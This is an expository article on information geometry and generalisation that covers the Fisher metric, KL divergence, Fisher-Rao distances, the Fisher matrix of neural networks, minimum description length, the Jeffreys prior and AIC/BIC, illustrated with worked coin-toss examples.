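# Information geometry and generalisation: the Fisher metric, model volume, dimension and curvature

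## A family of models as a curved space: the Fisher metric

Information geometry is a field of statistics that applies differential geometry, the mathematics of curved surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives, to families of probability distributions. Each distribution in a family becomes a point in a space, and the distance between two points depends on how easily we can distinguish the two distributions using data. The statistician C. R. Rao introduced the construction in 1945. Some of the later interest in it arose because models often predict new data less well than they fit the data at hand, and the shape of the family may explain part of that gap.

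### Log loss and the generalisation gap

A parametric family is a set of probability distributions, each specified by a list of numbers called parameters. The possible distributions for a coin toss form a family with one parameter, the probability p of heads. Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions form a family with two, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. A neural network that assigns probabilities to labels also defines a family. Its parameters are the network's weights, which can number in the billions.

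Statisticians commonly score a model in a family by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the outcome that occurred. With natural logarithms, the log loss is 0.69 nats for an outcome with predicted probability 0.5 and 4.6 nats for one with predicted probability 0.01. The training loss is the average log loss on the data used to fit the model. The test loss is the expected log loss on new data from the same source, and the generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss.

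Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times and gets seven heads. The member of the coin family with the lowest training loss is p = 0.7, at 0.611 nats per toss. Its average loss on further tosses of the same coin is 0.780 nats, so the generalisation gap is 0.169. The true distribution, p = 0.5, has an average loss of 0.693, and no model can do better because the tosses are random. The remaining 0.087 of the fitted model's loss comes from the error in its estimate of p.

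That remainder is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. For a true distribution t and a model q,

KL(t ‖ q) = Σₓ t(x) log( t(x) / q(x) ).

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Nielsen (2013), in *Cramér-Rao Lower Bound and Information Geometry*, writes it as the cross-entropy (the test loss of q) minus the entropy of t, which is the subtraction in the coin example. It is not an ordinary distance, because the divergence from p = 0.5 to p = 0.7 is 0.087 but the reverse is 0.082, and the triangle inequality can also fail. For very small changes of the parameters, the asymmetry disappears and the divergence defines a true geometric length.

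### The Fisher information matrix

The score of a model is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the parameters: a list of numbers, one per parameter, that records how much the log-probability of a given outcome would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The Fisher information matrix G has the entries

gᵢⱼ(θ) = E[ ∂ᵢ log p(x; θ) · ∂ⱼ log p(x; θ) ],

where θ is the list of parameters, ∂ᵢ is the derivative with respect to the i-th of them, and the expectation runs over outcomes x that the model itself generates. The average of the score is zero, because the probabilities sum to one for every value of θ. The matrix is therefore the covariance matrix of the score.

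For a coin, the score is 1/p after heads and −1/(1−p) after tails. Its mean is p · (1/p) − (1−p) · 1/(1−p) = 0. Its variance is 1/p + 1/(1−p) = 1/(p(1−p)), which is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 when p = 0.99.

The same matrix appears in the KL divergence between neighbouring members of the family. Fix θ and let δ be a small change in the parameters. The divergence from θ to θ + δ is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum and the expansion has no linear term. The quadratic term contains the expected second derivatives of the log-probability with their sign reversed. Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues (2023), in *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance*, give the short proof that these equal the entries of G: differentiate the statement that the probabilities sum to one, then differentiate it again. The result is

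KL(θ ‖ θ + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀ G(θ) δ.

For the step from p = 0.5 to p = 0.7, this formula gives ½ · 4 · 0.2² = 0.080. The exact value is 0.087.

The matrix also limits how precisely parameters can be estimated. By the Cramér-Rao bound, which Rao proved in the same 1945 paper, any unbiased estimate of a single parameter from n independent observations has a variance of at least 1/(n · g), where g is the Fisher information in one observation. For the coin this is p(1−p)/n, which is the variance of the observed share of heads. Where the Fisher information is large, a small change in the parameter noticeably changes the distribution of the data, so the parameter can be estimated precisely.

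Balasubramanian (1996), in *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions*, derives the Fisher matrix G from hypothesis testing. He starts from Stein's lemma, which describes how fast the chance of error falls as a statistician uses more observations to decide between two distributions. N observations cannot reliably distinguish θ from members θ + δ of the family with δᵀGδ ≤ 2κ/N, where κ is a constant that depends on the error rates. These members fill an ellipsoid around θ that is long in the directions where the predictions change slowly, and its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Counting such ellipsoids leads to the Fisher volume, the integral of √det G over the parameters.

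### Distances that do not depend on the coordinates

Parameters label the distributions in a family, and the choice of labels is partly arbitrary. A statistician can describe a coin by its probability of heads p or by its log-odds λ = log(p/(1−p)), and the set of distributions is the same. Changing the labels in this way is called reparametrisation, and a quantity meant to describe the family should not change under it.

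Changing the parameters changes both the entries of G and the size of a given step, and the two changes cancel. For a fair coin, the Fisher information is 4 in terms of p, but in terms of the log-odds λ it is p(1−p) = 0.25. Near p = 0.5, a step of 0.01 in p is a step of 0.04 in λ, and 4 · 0.01² and 0.25 · 0.04² are both 0.0004. Miyamoto and colleagues prove the general case with the chain rule. If A is the matrix of derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones, the new Fisher matrix is AᵀGA and a step δ in the new parameters is a step Aδ in the old ones, so δᵀ(AᵀGA)δ = (Aδ)ᵀG(Aδ).

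A rule that assigns a squared length to every small step in this way is called a Riemannian metric. The Fisher metric makes a parametric family into a statistical manifold, a curved space in which each point is a distribution. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps, and the Fisher-Rao distance between two distributions is the length of the shortest path between them within the family. This distance is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. For nearby distributions, half its square is approximately the KL divergence.

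The coin family is a line, so there is only one path between any two coins. Adding up steps of length dp/√(p(1−p)) gives the distance

d(p, q) = 2 | arcsin √p − arcsin √q |.

A shift from 0.5 to 0.6 covers a distance of about 0.20, and a shift from 0.89 to 0.99 covers about 0.48, although both change p by 0.1. The second distance is larger because those two coins are easier to tell apart. They give on average 11 tails and 1 tail in 100 tosses, so a modest sample can usually show which coin produced it. For n tosses the distances grow by a factor of √n, so one unit is roughly one standard error. In 100 tosses the first pair is 2 standard errors apart and the second nearly 5.

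The whole line, from a coin that always lands tails to one that always lands heads, has length π. *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* (2023) uses the same integral to normalise the Jeffreys prior, which spreads probability evenly over the manifold as measured by the Fisher metric. A prior that is flat in p depends on the choice of parameter, since it is not flat in λ. Balasubramanian gives the example of two parameters x and y, where a flat prior over them differs from a flat prior over the polar coordinates of the same plane. Saying that "all parameters are equally likely" is therefore an assumption about which coordinates to use.

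Half the squared Fisher distance approximates the KL divergence only locally, as the coin shows. When the probability of heads changes from 0.5 to 0.6, half the squared distance is 0.0203 and the divergence is 0.0204. When it changes from 0.89 to 0.99, half the squared distance is 0.113, while the divergence is 0.169 in one direction and 0.081 in the other. Replacing test loss with Fisher distance therefore requires the fitted model to be close to the truth, the family to be gently curved, or both.

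### Rao's proposal and Chentsov's theorem

Miyamoto and colleagues credit the American statistician Harold Hotelling with first suggesting a shortest-path distance under this metric, in 1930, 15 years before Rao published his version. By Nielsen's account, Rao took two infinitely close members of a family, whose densities differ by dp, and defined the squared distance between them as the variance of the relative discrepancy dp/p. Since dp/p is the change in log p, this variance is δᵀGδ.

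Every Riemannian metric is independent of the coordinates, so this property alone cannot justify choosing the Fisher metric. Nikolai Chentsov gave a stronger reason in a 1972 monograph, translated into English in 1982. His theorem relies on sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep all the information the data contain about the parameters. For example, the number of heads in n tosses is a sufficient statistic for a coin's probability p of heads. Once that number is known, every order of the tosses consistent with it is equally likely whatever p is, so the order carries no further information about p. The distance between two coins should therefore be the same whether one records every toss or only the number of heads.

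Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, states the original result that, among metrics defined on all models with finitely many possible outcomes, the Fisher metric is the only one, up to a constant factor, that every sufficient statistic leaves unchanged. Straight-line distance between lists of probabilities can change. For example, this distance is 0.141 between a coin with p = 0.5 and one with p = 0.6. Suppose we flip a second, fair coin after each head and write "red head" or "blue head" accordingly. The colour adds no information about p, yet the straight-line distance between the two three-outcome distributions falls to 0.122. The Fisher-Rao distance is 0.201 before and after. Chentsov's own formulation uses this kind of splitting, called a Markov embedding, as *Invariant metric under deformed Markov embeddings with overlapped supports* (2019) recounts.

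The restriction to finitely many outcomes excludes the Gaussian and many other models, and several authors have since loosened it. Dowty describes two extensions to continuous data, by Ay and colleagues and by Bauer and colleagues. He objects that both require the metric to extend to very large spaces of distributions, so a single model might still have some other natural metric. His own version covers exponential families, the class that includes coins, dice and Gaussians. It assumes only that the metric respects the family's standard sufficient statistic, scales in proportion to the number of observations, and satisfies a mild continuity condition. The proof uses the central limit theorem.

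The theorem establishes which metric respects the information in data. It is not about prediction error, so any claim that a property of the Fisher metric controls generalisation needs a separate argument.

### A sphere and a hyperbolic plane

With three possible outcomes the family has two free parameters, and the manifold is a surface. Take a distribution with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and send it to the point (2√p₁, 2√p₂, 2√p₃) in ordinary space. The squares of these coordinates add up to 4, so the point lies on a sphere of radius 2, in the octant where all coordinates are positive. Miyamoto and colleagues show that the map preserves Fisher lengths exactly. The Fisher-Rao distance is then the length of a great-circle arc:

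d(p, q) = 2 arccos( √(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + √(p₃q₃) ).

The distance between the distributions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) is about 1.43. The corners of the octant are the three distributions that make one outcome certain. Along each edge, one outcome has probability zero, so the edge is a copy of the coin family, a quarter of a circle of radius 2 with length π. The three edges meet at right angles, so the angles of this triangle add up to 270 degrees, which cannot happen on a flat sheet. The surface has intrinsic curvature, meaning curvature that shows up in distances and angles within the surface, and its value is 1/4 everywhere. The distance formula extends to any number of outcomes, with more terms in the sum and a sphere of higher dimension.

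The Gaussian family, by contrast, has negative curvature. Its Fisher matrix in μ and σ is diagonal, with entries 1/σ² and 2/σ², so a small step has squared length (dμ² + 2dσ²)/σ². If the variance σ² replaces σ as the parameter, the second entry becomes 1/(2σ⁴), but the geometry stays the same. Costa, Santos and Strapasson (2012), in *Fisher information distance*, show that this metric makes the half-plane of all pairs (μ, σ) a hyperbolic plane of constant curvature −1/2, where the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees.

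The distance between two Gaussians of equal width depends on the difference in their means relative to that width. Two Gaussians with σ = 0.75 and means 2 apart are at the same Fisher-Rao distance, 2.377, as two with σ = 1.5 and means 4 apart. The shortest path between two such Gaussians is an arc of an ellipse that passes through wider Gaussians, where a shift of the mean adds less length, and then returns to the original width. For the first pair, the path along which only the mean changes is longer, at 2/0.75 = 2.667. If the family allows only the mean to vary, 2.667 is the correct distance. Distance therefore depends on the family as well as on the two distributions, and enlarging a family can shorten the distances between its old members.

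### The Fisher matrix of a neural network

A neural network classifier takes an input x, such as an image, and computes one number for each possible label, called a logit. A softmax step exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities p. With fixed weights w, the network therefore defines a conditional distribution p(y | x, w) of the label y given the input. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) turns this into a family in the earlier sense by multiplying it by a fixed distribution of inputs. The input distribution does not depend on the weights, so it contributes nothing to the score.

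The score follows from the chain rule. The derivative of the log-probability of label y with respect to the logits is e − p, where e is the list that has a 1 in the position of y and zeros elsewhere; *Uncertainty quantification in neural network classifiers* (2023) gives the calculation. Let J(x) be the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The score with respect to the weights is then J(x)ᵀ(e − p). Averaging its products over labels y drawn from the network's own probabilities gives

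F(w) = Eₓ[ J(x)ᵀ ( diag(p) − p pᵀ ) J(x) ],

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) derives the same form for a wider class of outputs. Those labels come from the model's predictions. Substituting the observed labels gives the empirical Fisher, which is cheaper to compute and in general a different matrix.

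The middle factor is the Fisher matrix of a distribution over the labels in logit coordinates, so it is again the metric of the sphere. The Jacobian converts a step in the weights into a step in the logits. The squared length of a small change in the weights is therefore the squared distance that the network's predictions move on the sphere, averaged over inputs. With two labels and a single logit, the middle factor is p(1−p), the same as for the coin in log-odds. If the Jacobians are equal, an input for which the network gives a label probability 0.5 contributes about 25 times as much to the average as one for which it gives 0.99.

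For common choices of output and loss, this matrix equals the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, which is used in optimisation in place of the second derivatives of the training loss. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) lists softmax classification among these cases. The natural gradient, the direction of steepest descent when the Fisher metric measures step length, uses the inverse of the Fisher matrix.

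Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the quadratic formula for KL divergence inside language models. He perturbed activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes for a given input, rather than weights, so the Fisher matrix used derivatives with respect to activations. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, from 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, he compared the predicted change in the next-word distribution with the measured one. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, with a range from 0.948 to 1.224, and the prediction used no adjustable constant. The local geometry is therefore accurate for small changes in real networks. The experiment did not test whether these changes made the models' outputs more accurate.

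Miyamoto and colleagues require that different parameters give different distributions, and Balasubramanian considers only families in which the determinant of the Fisher matrix is never zero. Networks with rectified linear units break both assumptions. These units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so doubling the weights entering a unit and halving the weights leaving it changes no prediction. The two settings are joined by a path along which the predictions stay the same, and this path has Fisher length zero. A model is called singular if its Fisher matrix loses rank anywhere, as it does here. Fisher lengths also depend on the distribution of inputs, so a change of weights that has no effect on the predictions for one set of images may alter them for another.

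### Finite data

With unlimited data, the shape of the family would hardly matter for prediction. Balasubramanian points out that any consistent fitting procedure would then find the member closest to the truth, leaving only the question of how close that member is. With a finite sample, the observed frequencies deviate from the true probabilities, and the fit follows them. Seven heads in ten tosses moved the fitted coin a Fisher distance of 0.41 from the true one, or 1.3 standard errors. Half the square of that distance is close to the 0.087 nats of extra test loss.

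He gives two reasons why this problem should be worse for some families than for others. First, a family with more degrees of freedom can fit more of the chance variation in a sample. Second, a family may have one isolated member close to the truth while most of its members are far away, so a good fit depends on a precise choice of parameters that the next sample may not support. Both reasons concern the space around the best member, but they do not establish which features of that space affect the error on new data, or by how much. These features could include its dimension, volume and curvature, or the directions in which the data barely distinguish its members.

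## Dimension and volume as the cost of flexibility

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle in 1978. It recommends the family that allows the shortest description of the data. The code length of that description includes a term that measures the family's flexibility, which is its capacity to fit chance variation. In large samples this term depends on two geometric properties of the family, its dimension d (the number of free parameters) and its Fisher volume.

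### A code for a whole family

A lossless code represents every possible data set by its own string of symbols. For any probability distribution q over data sets, some code gives each data set x a string of length −log q(x), apart from rounding, and every code corresponds to a distribution in this way. Lengths are again in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Since the probabilities add up to 1, shorter strings for some data sets require longer strings for others.

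Suppose a statistician wants one code that works well whenever some member of a family of distributions fits the data well. For data x, the best member has the maximum-likelihood parameters θ̂(x), which give x the highest probability, and its code length is −log p(x; θ̂(x)). No single code reaches this length for every x, because the maximised probabilities add up to more than 1. In two tosses of a coin, for example, two heads have probability 1 under a coin that always lands heads, as do two tails under a coin that always lands tails. Each of the two mixed sequences has probability 1/4 under its best coin, a fair one, so the four maximised probabilities add up to 5/2.

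In 1987 Yuri Shtarkov solved the problem by dividing by this sum. The result is the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution,

p_NML(x) = p(x; θ̂(x)) / C, with C = Σ_y p(y; θ̂(y)),

where y runs over all data sets of the same size. For two tosses it assigns 0.4 to each of the uniform sequences and 0.1 to each of the mixed ones.

The regret of a code on the data x is the length it gives x minus the length under the best-fitting member. The NML code has the same regret on every data set, log C, which is 0.92 nats for two tosses. Any other distribution gives some data set a lower probability than NML does, since both distributions add up to 1, so its regret on that data set is larger than log C. The NML code is therefore the only one with the smallest possible worst-case regret, called the minimax regret, as *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows.

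Rissanen's stochastic complexity is the length of the NML code:

−log p_NML(x) = −log p(x; θ̂(x)) + log C.

The first part measures how well the family fits these data. The second part, log C, is the same for all data sets of a given size and measures how well the family could fit any of them. A family with a single member has C = 1, so its log C is zero. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, point out that adding distributions to a family can never reduce C.

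The ten tosses with seven heads from the previous section show the trade-off. Encoding the sequence with the best-fitting coin, p = 0.7, takes 6.11 nats. The sum C for ten tosses is 4.66, so the penalty is ln 4.66 = 1.54 nats and the total is 7.65. A code based on the fair coin alone takes 6.93 nats, so MDL selects the fair coin even though p = 0.7 fits better. With eight heads, the total for the coin family would have been 6.54 nats, and MDL would have selected it.

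### Rissanen's formula

For a coin, C has only n + 1 different terms, one for each number of heads, but for most families the sum is very hard to compute. Fukuzawa, Suzuki and Yamanishi (2025), in *Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code-Length on Riemannian Manifold Data Spaces*, review the methods developed for it, starting with Rissanen's 1996 approximation.

The form of the approximation follows from grouping the data sets by their fitted parameters. Each data set with fitted value θ contributes its probability under θ, so together they contribute the probability that a sample from θ leads back to the estimate θ. For 100 tosses, the sequences with 50 heads contribute the probability that a fair coin gives exactly 50 heads, which is 0.0796. In large samples the estimate is approximately Gaussian around θ, with covariance matrix (nG(θ))⁻¹, where G is the Fisher information matrix of one observation.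 The density of this Gaussian at its centre is (n/2π)^(d/2) √det G(θ). Integrating over all θ gives C, and taking the logarithm gives Rissanen's formula:

log C = (d/2) log(n/2π) + log V + o(1), with V = ∫ √det G(θ) dθ.

Here V is the Fisher volume and o(1) is a remainder that vanishes as n grows.

The coin family has dimension d = 1 and volume V = π, which is its Fisher length. For n = 100, the formula gives 1.384 + 1.145 = 2.53 nats, and the exact sum gives 2.58 nats. For n = 10, the formula gives 1.38 nats, and the exact sum gives 1.54 nats.

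C is roughly the number of members that can be distinguished from the data. It is 13.2 for 100 tosses and about twice that for 400, because the precision of an estimate improves with √n. Each additional parameter contributes another factor of √n, so the dimension multiplies log n in log C. The volume sets the overall scale of the count.

Two families of the same dimension can have different volumes. For example, a pair of coins tossed together, with separate probabilities of heads, has two parameters, and so does a three-sided die. The Fisher matrix for the coins is diagonal, so the volume of their family is π · π = 9.87. The die family is the octant of a sphere of radius 2 described in the previous section, with area 2π = 6.28. The formula therefore gives the coins a penalty log(π/2) = 0.45 nats larger at every sample size. The exact penalties for n = 100 are 5.16 nats for the coins and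 4.73 for the die.

Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, prove the formula for general smooth families, provided the fitted parameters lie in a bounded region away from the edge of the parameter space. They compare it with a result of Clarke and Barron, who measured regret against the true member of the family instead of the best-fitting one and averaged over data sets. Regret measured this way is d/2 nats lower, or 2.03 nats for the coin at n = 100, because the best-fitting member compresses its own training data better than the true member does, by half a nat per parameter on average.

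### The same price from Bayesian evidence

A Bayesian statistician can build a different code for the family by averaging its members over a prior w(θ):

q(x) = ∫ p(x; θ) w(θ) dθ.

This average is the evidence for the family. Lanterman (2000), in *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen*, approximates it by Laplace's method, which replaces a sharply peaked integrand by a Gaussian. Near its maximum, the log-probability of the data is

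log p(x; θ) ≈ log p(x; θ̂) − (n/2) (θ − θ̂)ᵀ Ĝ (θ − θ̂),

where Ĝ is the observed information matrix: the second derivatives of the log loss at θ̂, averaged over the actual data. In large samples the peak is so narrow that the prior is almost constant across it. The integral is then w(θ̂) times the volume under a Gaussian, which is (2π/n)^(d/2) / √det Ĝ. The code length is therefore

−log q(x) ≈ −log p(x; θ̂) + (d/2) log(n/2π) + ½ log det Ĝ − log w(θ̂).

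The dimension term appears under any prior, and the Jeffreys prior, w(θ) = √det G(θ) / V, adds the volume term. With this prior, the last two terms become log V + ½ log(det Ĝ / det G). In an exponential family, the observed information at the fitted parameters equals the Fisher information, so the ratio is 1 and the penalty is exactly Rissanen's. For 50 heads in 100 tosses, the evidence is 0.080 times the maximum likelihood. This factor is roughly the fraction of the coin family, measured by Fisher length, that fits the data about as well as the best coin.

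The agreement can fail outside exponential families. Takeuchi and Barron show that some data sets there keep the ratio away from 1 however large n becomes, so the worst-case regret of the Jeffreys average stays above the minimax value. They fix this by giving a little prior weight to a slightly larger family. The edge of the parameter space causes a separate problem, because the peak there loses part of its Gaussian shape. If all 100 tosses land heads, the regret under the Jeffreys prior is 2.88 nats instead of 2.53.

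Mera, Mateus and Carvalho (2020), in *On the minmax regret for statistical manifolds*, compute the integral directly on a curved manifold. They recover the dimension and volume terms, plus a correction of order 1/n involving the curvature.

### Counting distinguishable distributions

Both derivations start from probabilities and arrive at a volume. Balasubramanian instead starts by counting the distributions in a family that a finite sample can distinguish, and this count leads to the Jeffreys prior without any assumption about codes.

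The count uses the ellipsoids δᵀGδ ≤ 2κ/n from the previous section, which contain the members that n observations cannot reliably distinguish from θ. The constant κ comes from two error rates. A statistician keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting θ below some small ε, and counts the opposite error, accepting θ when another member θ′ is true, as too frequent above a level β*. By Stein's lemma the smallest achievable chance of that second error falls roughly as exp(−n KL(θ ‖ θ′)), which gives κ = log((1 − ε)/β*). The volume of the ellipsoid in parameter coordinates is

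(2πκ/n)^(d/2) / ( Γ(d/2 + 1) √det G(θ) ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For the coin the ellipsoid is an interval. If ε = 0.05 and β* = 0.35, then κ is 1. With 100 tosses, the interval around the fair coin runs from about 0.43 to 0.57, and the one around p = 0.9 from about 0.86 to 0.94.

Balasubramanian next covers the manifold with these ellipsoids. He divides it into small cells in which G hardly varies. In each cell he rescales the coordinates so that the ellipsoids become balls of equal size, then covers the cell with as few balls as possible. In two or more dimensions the balls must overlap, but the smallest covering uses the same number of balls per unit of rescaled volume in every cell. The rescaling multiplies the volume of a cell by √det G, so the number of balls in a cell is proportional to √det G times its original volume.

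He then gives each ellipsoid a weight of one over their total number. The constant κ, the covering density and the sample size all cancel. As n grows, the weight of any region approaches the integral of √det G over that region, divided by V. This limit is the Jeffreys prior. The total number of ellipsoids is proportional to n^(d/2) V, so its logarithm contains the same (d/2) log n and log V terms as Rissanen's formula. In the coin example with κ = 1, about 11 intervals cover the family, close to the 13.2 from the exact sum.

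The argument depends on weighting all ellipsoids equally wherever they lie, an assumption Balasubramanian calls translation invariance. He describes the argument as a construction rather than a derivation.

### The razor

With this weighting Balasubramanian defines the razor of a family, a measure of how well the family suits a true distribution t:

R_n = (1/V) ∫ exp(−n KL(t ‖ θ)) √det G(θ) dθ.

The exponential is close to 1 for members that n observations can barely tell from t, and close to 0 for members far from t. The razor is therefore roughly the share of the family's distinguishable members that lie near the truth, and a larger value is better. If θ* is the member closest to t, Laplace's method around θ* gives

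−log R_n = n KL(t ‖ θ*) + (d/2) log n + log V − (d/2) log 2π + ½ log(det H / det G) + O(1/n),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of KL(t ‖ θ) at θ*, and G is also taken there.

The term of order n measures inaccuracy, the distance from the truth to the nearest member of the family. It grows fastest, so with enough data the most accurate family is preferred. The term of order log n penalises dimension. The terms of order 1 contain the volume and the robustness term, ½ log(det H / det G), which depends on how the family bends near the truth. The terms of order 1/n involve higher derivatives of the metric and the divergence, and Balasubramanian suspects that they penalise curvature.

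When the true distribution is a fair coin and the model is the full coin family, θ* is the true parameter, so the order-n term and the robustness term are both zero. The exact razor at n = 100 is 0.0796, which gives −log R = 2.531. The formula without the 1/n terms gives 2.528.

The razor also predicts how much data a more flexible family needs before it becomes the better choice. Suppose the true coin has p = 0.6, and compare the fair coin with the family of all coins. The fair coin has no parameters and so no complexity penalty, but it loses 0.0201 nats per toss relative to the true coin. The family of all coins contains the true coin but has a penalty for its one parameter. If that penalty is only (1/2) log n, the family becomes the better choice after about 119 tosses. Including the volume and the factor 2π raises this to about 133.

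Computing the razor requires knowing t, the distribution a statistician is trying to learn. Balasubramanian shows that the evidence under the Jeffreys prior can be used in place of the razor. Under smoothness conditions, and after subtracting n times the entropy of t, each term in the expansion of the negative log evidence converges with high probability to the corresponding term of the razor.

### From compression to prediction

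A short code is also a good sequence of predictions. Any distribution q over whole sequences predicts each observation from the ones before it, and the rule for conditional probability gives

−log q(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σᵢ −log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The left side is the code length, and the right side is the total log loss of the predictions, each made before the observation arrived. Grünwald and Roos credit this result to Rissanen and Philip Dawid, who published it separately in 1984. The regret of a code is therefore also a forecaster's extra loss compared with the best single member of the family, chosen in hindsight. With the NML code, the average extra loss per observation is (log C)/n. For 100 coin tosses this is 0.026 nats per toss for every sequence, so no assumption about where the data come from is needed.

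A guarantee about test loss needs one more assumption: that the observations are independent draws from a distribution t. In round i the forecaster has seen i − 1 observations and predicts a new one, so its expected excess loss in that round is the KL divergence from t to its prediction. The best member in hindsight does at least as well on the data as any fixed member. Taking expectations therefore gives

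(1/n) Σᵢ E[ KL(t ‖ q(· | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)) ] ≤ min_θ KL(t ‖ θ) + (log C)/n.

If t belongs to the family, the first term on the right is zero, so the average excess test loss over the n rounds is at most the price of flexibility divided by n.

This bound covers an average over all sample sizes from 0 to n − 1, not the loss of a model trained on all n observations. The total is about (d/2) log n if round i adds about d/(2i). Grünwald and Roos conclude that the error must be of order 1/i in most rounds, but they list proving what the expected error is at a particular sample size as an open problem.

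When the sample grows from n to n + 1, Rissanen's formula increases by (d/2) log((n + 1)/n), which is about d/(2n). The volume term, log V, cancels because it does not depend on n. It adds a fixed amount to the forecaster's cumulative loss, most of it in the early rounds. If two families have the same dimension and both contain the true distribution, the formula therefore gives no reason to expect the one with the larger volume to predict the next observation worse in a large sample.

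The forecaster also differs from a fitted model. Someone who always predicts with the best-fitting coin forecasts heads with certainty after one head, and incurs an infinite loss if a tail follows. The Jeffreys average predicts heads with probability (h + ½)/(m + 1) after h heads in m tosses. After seven heads in ten it gives 0.682 instead of 0.7, and its excess test loss on a fair coin is 0.071 nats instead of 0.087. Such an average generally lies outside the family. Grünwald and Kotłowski proved in 2010, as Grünwald and Roos report, that no rule that always predicts with a member of the family achieves a total of (d/2) log n in general when the data come from outside it. In the one-parameter case they studied, the total is (1/2) log n times the ratio of the data's variance to the variance under the closest member.

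The NML forecaster has a practical drawback too, since its predictions depend on the length of the whole sequence. Two tails in a row have NML probability 0.4 if the sequence ends there, but 0.397 if a third toss will follow.

Some results do apply at a single sample size. In 1991 Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover studied a two-part code that first describes a member chosen from a grid and then uses that member to describe the data. They bounded the error of the member with the shortest total description by the index of resolvability, which is the minimum over members of the member's description length divided by n plus its KL divergence from the truth. According to Balasubramanian, when the family contains or closely approximates the truth, the bound for an optimal grid is about (d/2)(log n)/n plus terms of order 1/n, and the Jeffreys prior gives the best worst case. The bound concerns the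 Hellinger distance, which is half the straight-line distance between two points on the sphere of the previous section. It decreases more slowly than d/(2n) by a factor of log n.

Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that when none of the families being compared contains the truth, MDL can select arbitrarily bad models in ordinary linear regression, even at fairly large sample sizes and when a much better model is available. The cumulative guarantee for each family still holds, but a shorter code need not mean a better choice of family.

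### AIC and BIC

Two common criteria for choosing between families penalise a family only for its dimension d. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), published by Hirotugu Akaike in 1973, selects the family with the smallest −log p(x; θ̂) + d. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), published by Gideon Schwarz in 1978, replaces the penalty d with (d/2) log n.

The AIC penalty estimates the generalisation gap. For a large sample from a member of the family, the fitted model's total training loss is on average d/2 nats below the truth's, and its expected total loss on n new observations is d/2 nats above the truth's. The gap is therefore d/n per observation, and AIC divided by n estimates the test loss. BIC approximates the Bayesian evidence by dropping every term that does not grow with n, including the volume. Lanterman reports that keeping the 2π term, as David Draper proposed in 1995,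 improves the approximation in some examples and worsens it in others.

The penalties lead to different decisions. For 100 tosses, the table gives each criterion's penalty for one free parameter and the smallest number of heads, above 50, at which that criterion selects the family of all coins over the fair coin alone.

| Criterion | Penalty for d = 1, n = 100 | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.00 | 58 |
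| BIC | 2.30 | 61 |
| Exact NML price | 2.58 | 62 |

The best criterion depends on whether the goal is to identify the true family or to predict well. Grünwald and Roos describe this trade-off for a finite list of candidate families. If at least one family contains the true distribution, BIC eventually selects the smallest that does, whereas the chance that AIC selects one that is too large never falls to zero. AIC is better for prediction, because predictions from the family it selects can approach the best possible ones faster by a factor of order log n. MDL with the NML or Jeffreys code behaves like BIC in large samples. Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that no criterion can have both advantages in full. A later code, the switch distribution, comes close. It first predicts with the simpler family, then changes to the larger one partway through the data. It selects the right family in the long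 run and loses only a factor of order log log n in prediction.

Accounting for the volume can therefore improve a description of the data without improving predictions from the selected family. It is mainly useful for comparing families with the same number of parameters, which AIC and BIC distinguish only by fit. Grünwald and Roos cite simulations by Roos and Zou of Markov chains and Bayesian networks, in which the Fisher volume differed systematically between models with the same number of parameters.

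### Volumes of logistic regression models

Logistic regression shows how much the volume can depend on the inputs. The model predicts n binary labels from q covariates, which are measured properties of each case. It sets the log-odds of each label to a weighted sum of that case's covariates, and the q weights are the parameters. Dowty (2014), in *Volumes of logistic regression models with applications to model selection*, proved that the Fisher volume of every such model is finite and satisfies

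π^q ≤ V ≤ (n choose q) π^q,

where (n choose q) is the number of ways to pick q of the n cases. The metric here uses the information in all n labels together, so the growth with n is already inside the volume, and the price is approximately log V − (q/2) log 2π.

His proof starts from n independent coins, one for each label. The possible biases of each coin form a line of length π in the Fisher metric, so the whole family is a flat n-dimensional cube with sides of length π. A logistic regression is a q-dimensional surface inside this cube. A generalisation of Pythagoras' theorem then bounds the area of the surface by the sum of the areas of its projections onto the q-dimensional faces of the cube.

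The simplest interesting example has two labels and one covariate. If the covariate is 1 for both cases, the two coins always have the same probability, and the model is the diagonal of a square, with length √2 π. If the covariate is 1 for the first case and 0 for the second, the second coin is fair whatever the weight, and the model is a straight line of length π. If the 0 is replaced by a tiny positive number, the first coin's probability still moves from almost 0 to almost 1 while the second stays near 0.5, but the second coin's probability approaches 0 or 1 at enormous negative or positive weights. The model is then a path of three nearly straight pieces with a total length close to 2π.

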